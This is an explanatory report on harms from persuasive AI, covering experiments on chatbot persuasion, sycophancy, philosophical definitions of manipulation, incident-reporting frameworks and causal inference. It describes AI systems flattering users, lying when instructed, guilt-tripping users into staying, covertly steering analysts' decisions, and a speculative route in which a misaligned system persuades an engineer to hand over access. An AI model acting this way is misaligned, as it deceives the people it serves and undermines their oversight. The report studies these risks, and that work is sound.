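# Harms from persuasive AI: speculative threats and demonstrated damage

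## Persuasive AI and the dispute over its dangers

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe, feel or do. At present the term mostly refers to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can argue for as long as the other person wants to continue. They run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Persuasion means any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, whether good or bad, and the same chatbot could help someone quit smoking or help a swindler empty someone's bank account.

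The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have each warned, in different terms, of machines that are more persuasive than people. In the strongest versions of this warning, a whole civilisation loses the ability to judge for itself. Researchers measure a much narrower effect. They pay people to chat with a language model and then check how far an opinion has moved. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites what is probably the largest public study of this kind, by the UK's AI Security Institute and outside researchers. Attitudes to political questions moved by about 10 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, likens this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. Other evidence comes from individual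 cases, such as a family's lawsuit over an injury to one user.

People who disagree about the danger often accept the same experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) grants that the best models now out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in studies. But he argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can get this technology, so if it worked outside the laboratory, the results should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon also expects limited effects, arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading those who are already listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

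*Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan of the University of Bath, suggests that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, more than in the force of any one message. It cites AI developers' transparency reports, which describe, for example, accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts on both sides of politics. Tadepalli and the Bath researchers can both be right, because Tadepalli is looking for persuasion that worked, while the researchers cite operations that were carried out, whether or not they persuaded anyone.

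The disagreement has practical consequences for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies to advanced AI generally. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

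### How a chatbot comes to persuade

A language model can learn to persuade without anyone designing it to. It first learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of human writing, which includes sermons, sales letters, closing speeches to juries and many arguments on internet forums. To predict how such texts continue, the model has to learn how people make a case, including which objection tends to follow which claim, what tone suits a grieving reader, and where in a paragraph the statistic usually goes.

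Next, the developer trains the model on human approval. People compare answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. This is a large part of why chatbots are helpful and polite. It also rewards anything else people like in an answer, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. Raters cannot always tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, and when they cannot, the training rewards the convincing one.

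A developer can also train for persuasion directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) treats a conversation as a game between a sender, who wants the other party to hold some belief, and a receiver. The sender's score is

$$J_{\text{pers}} = \mu_T - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the receiver's belief at the start and $\mu_T$ the belief at the end, with higher values closer to what the sender wants. A sender who moves a receiver from 40 to 55 scores 15. The formula has no term for honesty, so an invented statistic earns as much as a true one if it moves the receiver equally far. The paper therefore adds a separate measure of tactics, with a list of 42 persuasion strategies. It classes 11 of them as misaligned, because they distort the facts or coerce the receiver. Training of this kind seems to matter a good deal: in the AI Security Institute's study,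 as Simon reports, extra training towards persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness more than greater size did.

A chatbot's instructions also affect which way it persuades people and how effectively. Whoever deploys a chatbot, often a business that rents the model from its developer, can begin every conversation with instructions, normally hidden from users, that set the bot's role and purpose. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants' beliefs moved substantially in the direction the model argued. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the conspiracies.

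Conversation can make AI more persuasive because a chatbot can respond to a person's actual objections, whereas a television advertisement has to guess at them. In the study Simon describes, conversation was about 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single static message, depending on the model. Hinds and colleagues add that readers take fluency, coherence and detail as signs of expertise, even when the information is wrong. They also note that talking with an AI system can shift people's views when persuasion is not its purpose. For example, a summary of a tax proposal presents certain facts in a certain order, and a different selection might leave a different impression.

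### Four routes to harm

Who, if anyone, wants the person to change? The answer separates four routes by which persuasive AI could do damage.

In deliberate use, an operator directs AI at other people to achieve the operator's own aim. The operator might be a campaign seeking votes, a fraudster seeking a bank transfer or a government trying to create division in a neighbouring country. Cost may matter here as much as eloquence. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign using language models pays between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods.

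When a chatbot is tuned commercially, the company that runs it chooses the aim. A company that earns more when users stay longer, subscribe or buy has a reason to adjust its product towards those ends. The product can become manipulative without any employee intending it, if the company tests several versions and keeps the one with the best numbers. Chatbots also get more opportunities to influence users as they take on errands. OpenAI now sells access to agents called "dots", which run continuously and act without a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can watch a user's email and calendar and, for some subscribers in the United States, pay for purchases once the user confirms. Such an assistant is well placed to influence many buying decisions, even if its maker never tries to.

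Unintended reinforcement occurs when a chatbot strengthens a user's existing belief without any aim to do so. The usual cause is sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du and Xie, 2025) describes sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation and divides it into three types by what the chatbot validates. Informational sycophancy concerns facts, as when a chatbot confirms a wrong date. Cognitive sycophancy concerns the user's evaluations, such as a high opinion of a bad business plan. Affective sycophancy concerns feelings, such as anger at a sister who may not deserve it.

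Reinforcement of this sort is not strictly persuasion, because nobody is trying to change the user's belief. The score $J_{\text{pers}}$ also doesn't capture it, because there is no sender with a preferred belief and the user's belief may hardly move. The belief was already strong, and the chatbot keeps it from weakening. An experiment that measures only changes in belief could miss this effect.

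Sycophancy and persuasion can also work together. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a paper on spoken conversations, distinguishes a model's stance from its demeanour. A model could sound agreeable while the content of its answers pushes against the user's view, and the user might not recognise this as influence. The paper likens this to dark patterns, website designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make.

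The remaining possibility is that training leaves a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its user chose. Tadepalli describes the classic worry that such a system could convince people to act on its behalf before it could act in the world by itself. Persuasion would then be one way humans lose control of AI, and the target might be a single engineer with the right password rather than an electorate.

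Bengio and colleagues classify these risks differently. They place influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, so persuasion can come up in three parts of their review. An actual case may also involve more than one route to harm. For example, a company might offer a chatbot as a friend or partner and tune it for long conversations. If a lonely user brings it a delusion, the tuning keeps the conversation going and the chatbot's sycophancy reinforces the delusion, though the company only wanted longer conversations.

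### How researchers measure influence

Most of the figures in this field come from randomised experiments. Researchers assign people to different treatments by chance, so that the groups do not differ systematically in age, temperament or prior opinion, and then compare the results. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes one such experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farm cooperative's advice programme. At each of four decisions they had two defensible options, and a coin toss they did not know about determined which one the agent favoured. Analysts who already had a view gave it up 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Because the coin toss decided whether the agent agreed with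 them, differences between the analysts are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Many experiments include a control group of people who get no persuasive treatment, to show what would have happened without it. In a between-subjects design, each person goes through only one version of the experiment. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this design with 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* to study AI manipulation in decisions about purchases and personal conflicts.

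In a hypothetical study, a random half of 200 people talk with a chatbot that argues for a proposed congestion charge, while the other half, the control group, chat with it about gardening. All 200 then rate the charge from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely for). The first group averages 58 and the control group 50, so the shift is 8 points. Comparing with a control group is better than just asking the same people before and after, because opinions also drift with the news, and some people answer differently the second time they hear a question.

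An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. Costello and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their data, where arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of belief than arguing for it did.

A different two hundred people would have given a slightly different result. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, usually at 95%. This is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect 95% of the time over many repetitions of the experiment. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 25 points, the interval for the congestion charge runs from about 1 point to about 15. With a thousand people in each group and the same averages, it would run from about 6 to about 10. If an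 interval includes zero, the experiment has not ruled out the possibility of no effect.

For outcomes with a yes or no answer, such as whether someone donated, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. In Anthropic's test, the odds that an analyst would switch were 60 to 40, or 1.5, with a disagreeing agent and 6 to 94, or about 0.06, with an agreeing one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 23; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The percentages differ only tenfold, so anyone who reads an odds ratio as "times as likely" will overestimate the effect. For rare events, the odds ratio and the ratio of the percentages are nearly the same.

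Preregistration means that researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they collect any data. It guards against selective reporting. If a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes and the chatbot has no effect on any of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for a real effect ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). Without a filed plan, the team can publish that result and leave out the others.

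In an observational study, researchers use chat logs, surveys or medical records to look at what people did without being assigned to do it. Suppose that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought it out, or the loss of a job may have led to both. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. But they have little choice of method for some questions, because no ethics board would let them randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that feeds their delusions for six months.

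### Why small rates can matter

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Mediasat reports that by early December OpenAI was citing more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT alone, with over 100 million people paying for it. These are the company's own figures. OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, says users increasingly ask about money and health as well as code and essays.

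With that many users, a harm too rare for any ordinary experiment to detect can still affect a great many people. As a hypothetical example, if one user in 100,000 suffered a particular harm in a given week, that would be 12,000 people a week. A study with 3,996 participants, as many as Costello and colleagues had across four experiments, would have only about a 4% chance of including even one of them. The same arithmetic applies to benefits, and the result is only as reliable as the assumed rate. A rate of one in ten million would mean 120 people a week.

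## Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Any count of harmed users depends on how harm is defined. People also use the word "manipulation" for everything from sales tricks to brainwashing. Researchers who study persuasive AI have mostly borrowed their definitions from philosophers, who disagree about them too.

Suppose an energy company sells boilers through a chatbot, and a man asks it whether to replace his old one. If the chatbot gives him the running costs of both boilers and the source of the figures, it is using rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons he can inspect and reject. If it keeps hinting that only a bad father would risk the old boiler for another winter, it is using manipulation, which bypasses or weakens his ability to reason. If it falsely tells him that the government will ban his model next year, it is using deception, which plants a false belief.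 If it threatens to cut off his gas unless he signs, it is using coercion, which leaves him no other acceptable option. An order form with the new boiler already ticked would be a nudge, which steers people by changing how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They exclude coercion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. They call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. One conversation can contain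 both kinds of persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites sound medical research and also shames a client about his body.

### Hidden influence and faulty mental states

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target doesn't know what is influencing her and couldn't easily find out. Coercion and rational persuasion are both open. A mugging victim, for example, knows why he handed over his wallet. Only some nudges are hidden. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels help people reflect, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers.

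Most people would call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, but this definition excludes them when nothing is hidden, as when a teenager nags for a phone. Susser and colleagues reply that once people notice an influence, they can take it into account, so an obvious guilt trip is only a failed attempt at manipulation. That reply seems too lenient, because people often know that a relative is guilt-tripping them and give in anyway.

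The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to put someone into a faulty mental state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This covers guilt trips, hidden or not, because the guilt is undeserved or excessive. It fits nagging less well, since a parent worn down by nagging may have no false beliefs. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to such cases, arguing that people who yield to pressure make the different mistake of acting against their own better judgment. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way.

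Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. Suppose a man believes a false rumour about a vaccine and frightens other parents with it. By an objective standard he has manipulated them, because he has given them a false belief and a needless fear, but by his own standard he has only warned them.

### Can a chatbot manipulate without meaning to?

The standard matters more for a chatbot, because it may have no opinions or intentions of its own. Susser and colleagues say manipulation requires intent, and so does Noggle. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's theory "influencer-centered" because it defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. If Susser and colleagues and Noggle are right, and chatbots intend nothing, then a chatbot can't manipulate anyone, although a person can use one to do so.

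Even among people, the intent to manipulate may be hard to find. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, making them feel guilty without realizing it. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether manipulation requires intent, using the example of software that tests which notifications hold users longest and chooses ones that anyone would call manipulative if a person had written them. One response is to drop the intent requirement, and another is to keep it and deny that the software is manipulating users. Some philosophers look for a position in between. Michael Klenk, for instance, thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method shows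 the target any good reasons. Another suggestion is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

A definition without intent works better for measuring harm to users. A guilt-inducing message that keeps a user up until three in the morning does the same harm whether an employee or a training process produced it. El-Sayed and colleagues judge an AI output only by its likely effect and how it produces that effect. Intent still matters for blame, since a company that orders such messages is more culpable than one that fails to check for them.

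### Harm from the attempt and harm from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulation attempt itself, whatever its result. Outcome harm is the damage to the person or to others that follows when influence changes what the person believes or does.

Honest advice can cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. In another of their examples, an AI system gives a person sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person later develops an eating disorder. The same advice can also help one user and harm another, as when counting calories helps one person reach a healthy weight but endangers someone who is already underweight.

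A manipulation attempt can also fail. If the man with the old boiler laughs at the remark about bad fathers and changes nothing, he has suffered no outcome harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports Google DeepMind's experiments with these definitions, still counts the attempt as a process harm because it did not respect his capacity to decide for himself. "Wrong" may be a better word for this than "harm", since a burglar who finds the door locked has wronged the homeowner even if she has lost nothing.

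Manipulation can benefit its target. For example, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner may be tempted to go back, and a friend may manipulate her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say the friend did the right thing, but that an honest way of doing it would have been better. On this view, manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it.

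El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harms partly because, they say, there is widespread consensus against them. Philosophers are more divided than that suggests. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. The consensus is probably stronger about the worst cases than about mild ones such as flattery.

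### Four test cases

Influence through emotion isn't manipulative in itself. Fear and guilt can be reasonable responses to the facts, and an appeal to the Golden Rule works by asking someone to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. If every emotional appeal were manipulative, the only decent way to influence anyone would be to present evidence without appealing to emotion. On Noggle's account, whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion suits the situation.

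A health chatbot might show a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung and tell him truthfully how dangerous smoking is. The fear suits the danger and the chatbot's purpose is obvious, so the warning passes both Noggle's test and that of Susser and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such warnings aren't obviously manipulative even when they tell the smoker nothing new. But El-Sayed and colleagues point out that fearmongering may work better on people prone to anxiety. If the chatbot singled out a man with panic attacks and sent him the photograph when he was least able to think, it would be exploiting his weakness even though its statement was true.

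Suppose a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot, and it begs her to stay, saying it will be lonely. If AI systems have no emotions, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, the message gives a false impression. Even a user who knows this may feel guilty, and guilt is out of place towards a program that can't be hurt. Noggle's test therefore points to manipulation, if we leave aside whether a chatbot can intend anything. Susser and colleagues' definition is harder to apply because the guilt trip isn't hidden, though the user may not realise that the company earns more when she stays. If this is manipulation, the chatbot wrongs her even if she logs off at once. If she stays and is too tired to work the next day, she also suffers outcome harm.

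A one-sided selection of true facts is a harder case. A chatbot might give a voter thirty accurate statistics against a new railway and none in its favour. Each would pass a fact-check, but the voter could still come away with a false idea of how strong the case is. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion. But lawyers and campaigners routinely select their facts too, and few people feel manipulated by a leaflet with a party logo on it. The main difference is whether the voter knows he is hearing from an advocate. A chatbot that presents itself as a neutral guide to the railway debate misleads him about what he is reading.

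The last case is a chatbot that warmly agrees with a user's false belief, for example that her colleagues are plotting against her. Reinforcing a belief isn't strictly persuasion, but El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also covers it. Because a chatbot can also confirm a false belief by mistake, some test is needed to distinguish mistakes from deference to the user. Klenk's idea of negligence suggests changing the user's stated opinion while keeping the evidence the same. If the chatbot's answer changes too, it is following the user's opinion instead of the evidence. In either case, the user may suffer outcome harm if she acts on her belief and resigns.

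### What losing autonomy would mean

Many writers object to manipulation because they think it undermines autonomy. Susser and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity for "self-authorship", or making one's own decisions for reasons one can recognise and reflect on. Influence alone doesn't take away this capacity, because people can usually notice the many influences on them and allow for them.

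A person could lose autonomy by losing control of a single decision. Suppose a woman takes out an expensive loan because a chatbot brought up the offer on evenings when she sounded worried about money. When asked why she took the loan, she gives reasons that sound sensible but had little to do with her decision. When she finds out what happened, she feels manipulated. A deeper loss would affect how she makes decisions in general. She might come to doubt her judgment so much that she wouldn't make any important choice until the chatbot told her what to do.

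*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need empirical evidence to show a loss of autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that a manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice. Those who link manipulation to lost autonomy respond that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, which is a kind of loss of autonomy. That response works well for the loan, but it doesn't show that one bad loan damages the woman's ability to make her next decision, and neither does an experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions. To show that kind of damage, researchers would need to test, for example, whether people can still identify their real reasons or change their minds when they see new evidence.

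### Is persuasion by evidence a benefit?

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks the experiments on political persuasion are good news. He discusses two large studies in which models argued with people about candidates or policies. In one, researchers told models to use various techniques from psychology, and the most persuasive strategy was to provide facts and evidence. Whatever the strategy, conversations with more information were more persuasive. Stafford concludes that language models persuade people the way anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. If so, the experiments show that people respond to reasons even on divisive subjects.

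People can't check facts as fast as a chatbot produces them. If a chatbot makes thirty factual claims in ten minutes and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them all would take an hour and a half, and few people would do it. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, but here the person hardly scrutinizes it. They may instead be relying on the mental shortcut that anyone with so many facts is probably right. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about arguments in technical language that the audience can't understand, which they regard as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

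Stafford's own account partly supports the objection. He reports that in one of the studies, the more persuasive and advanced models tended to be less accurate, although inaccuracy didn't make them more persuasive. He compares this to the philosophical notion of bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. But he expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. He also points out that books full of lies have existed for thousands of years, and that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary discussion help people deal with them.

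Stafford may be right about the long run, but the objection is about a single conversation, in which the user has to decide what to believe before any correction arrives. Corrections may also come more slowly for chatbots than for books, because thousands of people can read and discuss the same book, while a false claim in a private chat may have only one reader.

### Comparing chatbots with informed deliberation

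People who disagree about a policy also tend to disagree about whether a chatbot moved someone in the right direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes to get round this by comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that opinions formed this way are better informed, and that people reach them through reasons they accept. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction, that is some evidence that their influence is benign.

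To test this, they took 65 proposals from four earlier American polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six leading models. Most participants discussed a set of these proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The average change of opinion on each proposal after the policy chats was positively associated with the change in the original polls. An association this strong would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02 for the general political questions and 0.01 for those about chatbots). The researchers found no such link in the control group.

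However, the chats did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the chats it was essentially unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group, so the policy discussions may not have been the cause. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the models failed to reduce polarisation, but they didn't test this.

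They acknowledge that no deliberative poll is free of bias, because experts have to choose the briefing materials, and that old polls go out of date. A chatbot might also have better information than the poll's participants did, in which case it would be unfair to penalise it for disagreeing with them. They advise against training models to match the polls.

The benchmark compares results, although Hewitt and colleagues describe it as a test of process. A chatbot could score well by frightening or flattering people into the views that deliberation would have produced, even though it had manipulated every one of them. The method therefore can't detect process harm without a separate check of what the chatbot said. It also works only for questions on which someone has held a deliberative poll, which excludes personal decisions such as whether a particular user should leave her husband or stop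 taking her medication.

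## What separates a speculative threat from a demonstrated harm

Defining a harm establishes what researchers should look for, but not whether it has happened to anyone. People who doubt a feared harm often call it "speculative", by which they may mean that nobody has observed it, that it is improbable, or that the claim is too vague to test. One of these objections can be right when the others are wrong.

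The prediction that within five years a chatbot will persuade a juror to change her vote in a murder trial is specific enough to check, and it is plausible because most jurors own a phone. It is still speculative if no court has recorded such a case. A harm can also be thoroughly documented even though it is unlikely to happen to any one person, as with death by lightning.

Nobody can test the claim that AI is eroding our ability to think until its supporters say which ability they mean, in whom, and how far they expect it to fall. Many people find the claim likely, and some would say they can already see it happening. But vagueness can make a claim sound more probable, because more outcomes would seem to confirm it.

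More data can't support a vague claim until someone makes the claim specific. When nobody has observed a harm, it matters whether anyone looked for it. For example, if a hospital never asks its patients about chatbots, its records are weak evidence that chatbots have harmed none of them.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that might happen. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health (including their mental health), to critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event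 that could plausibly lead to such harm, and the term includes near misses.

The OECD doesn't specify how likely "plausibly" means, so a hazard may be anything from a recent near miss to a weakness that might cause harm in ten years. Its definitions also fit process harm poorly. If a chatbot tries to manipulate a customer and fails, the attempt is probably only a hazard, unless it violated one of the customer's rights. Someone who counts every manipulation attempt as a harm will therefore count more harms than someone who follows the OECD.

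Other researchers define the same terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", so a near miss counts as an incident. Anyone comparing two counts of AI incidents has to check which definition each count is based on.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Under this framework, an AI harm has four elements: someone or something that suffers, a harm that occurred or could reasonably have occurred, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann and Frase do not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance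 check. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

CSET also divides harm into tangible and intangible. A third party can verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a lost salary. Intangible harms, such as distress or loss of trust, are harder to establish, and CSET's annotators disagreed about them more often. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the match. Some people would say the fans were only disappointed, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered real distress.

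This complicates the study of persuasion, because the damage often begins in someone's mind and becomes tangible only later, when the person empties a bank account or needs treatment. When CSET applied its framework to a public database of AI incidents, it did not try to separate actual from potential harm in the intangible cases, because the distinction was too unclear and the reports had too little detail. That version of the framework also had no separate category for psychological harm.

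### Five kinds of evidence

There are five kinds of evidence for a harm from persuasive AI: mechanism, laboratory effect, occurrence in use, attributable injury and measured prevalence. This list is the report's synthesis, not an official standard. The hypothetical claim that chatbots persuade people to stop taking prescribed medicines will illustrate how the kinds differ.

Evidence of a mechanism shows how the system could cause the harm. For the medicines claim, researchers might vary the user's stated opinion of the pills and find that the chatbot supports stopping them whenever that opinion is negative. Sycophancy would then be a credible route to harm. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that prevention depends on understanding how harm comes about in practice, rather than in theory, and uses records of real incidents to study this. But even strong evidence of a mechanism doesn't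 show whether users listen to the chatbot.

A laboratory effect is a change in beliefs or behaviour that the system causes in a controlled experiment. Here, people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot might become less willing than a control group to take an imaginary drug. That would show that the chatbot can influence people, but not that someone with a real illness, a doctor and a worried husband would respond the same way, or that the effect would last a month. Experimenters also have to stop well short of causing serious harm, so they usually measure something milder, such as what people intend to do.

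Occurrence in use means that the behaviour happens outside the laboratory. Chat logs, police files or a developer's monitoring might show a chatbot telling real patients to throw away their tablets. Whether the patients did so is a separate question, and chat logs often don't show it because they end when the user closes the window.

An attributable injury is identifiable damage that evidence shows the AI's influence contributed to. The evidence might combine a hospital record, a log of the patient's conversation with the AI the night before, and testimony that she had taken her tablets reliably until then. One good case proves that the harm can happen, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does.

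Measured prevalence is the rate of the harm in a defined group of people over a defined period. The method has to find cases whether or not anyone complains, for example by surveying a random sample of patients. A rate alone doesn't reveal the cause, and it may go out of date when the developer replaces the model. Researchers often obtain a measured rate last. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

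The evidence does not have to arrive in this order. In the early 1960s, doctors noticed severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and raised the alarm before anyone understood how the drug caused them. A lawsuit over a chatbot may likewise come before any experiment. But the thalidomide cases were unusually informative because such defects were otherwise extremely rare. Breakdowns, divorces and suicides were common before chatbots existed, so a similar number of cases among chatbot users would be much weaker evidence.

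### Would it have happened anyway?

Attributing an injury to a chatbot requires asking what would have happened without it. Hoffmann and Frase's definition counts a harm only if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently, though the AI need not be the only cause.

Whether a chatbot caused harm can depend on whether we compare what happened with having no chatbot or with having one that behaved differently. Imagine a man who is already becoming delusional and confides in a chatbot, which agrees with him for three weeks. He might have become just as ill without any chatbot, but he might have recovered if the chatbot had urged him to see a doctor in the first week. In that case, the way the company built the chatbot made a difference to him, even though the chatbot's existence did not.

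Across a whole population, the corresponding idea is marginal risk, the harm AI adds beyond what existing tools already cause. Simon cites costs per persuaded voter of $48 to $75 with language models and $100 without. At those rates, a $1 million campaign would persuade 10,000 people without AI and roughly 13,000 to 21,000 with it. Only the difference, about 3,000 to 11,000 voters, is AI's marginal effect.

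The marginal risk of AI depends on what would have happened without it. AI may have added little except speed to a fraud if the fraudsters would otherwise have hired human writers, but it may account for the entire fraud if they could never have afforded them. Marginal risk can also be negative, as when someone talks to a chatbot that corrects him instead of spending the evening on a conspiracy forum.

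### Which cases come to light

Researchers rarely see a random sample of harms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in reputable news outlets. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all cases worldwide. The public database that CSET used contained over 540 incidents by June 2023, and more than 99% of its reports were in English. Hoffmann and Frase think it probably over-represents newsworthy harms. They also note that this database and another both show incidents rising steeply but differ substantially in their totals.

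News coverage is also a poor guide to trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can grow because the harm is spreading, because one lawsuit attracted many reports, or because coverage of other themes has fallen.

Case records of harm from persuasion could overrepresent rare, severe harms relative to common, mild ones. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues hold, then the people it works on best don't know they have anything to report. People who realise they fell for a scam may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot, however, is likely to make the news. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes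 an "information vacuum" that leaves most people unaware of the actual damage AI causes.

### Inferring a cause without an experiment

Medical researchers have long had to identify causes they could not ethically test on people. In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, proposed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. People now call them the Bradford Hill criteria, though he called them viewpoints and thought none could settle the matter alone. They also work for claims about chatbots, such as the claim that long nightly sessions with a companion chatbot bring on delusions.

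Strength means the size of the association. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, a gap that is hard to explain away, whereas a small excess of delusions among heavy users might just reflect how those users already differed from other people. Consistency means that different researchers find the association in different places and with different chatbots. Specificity means that the exposure is associated with a particular outcome rather than many unrelated ones.

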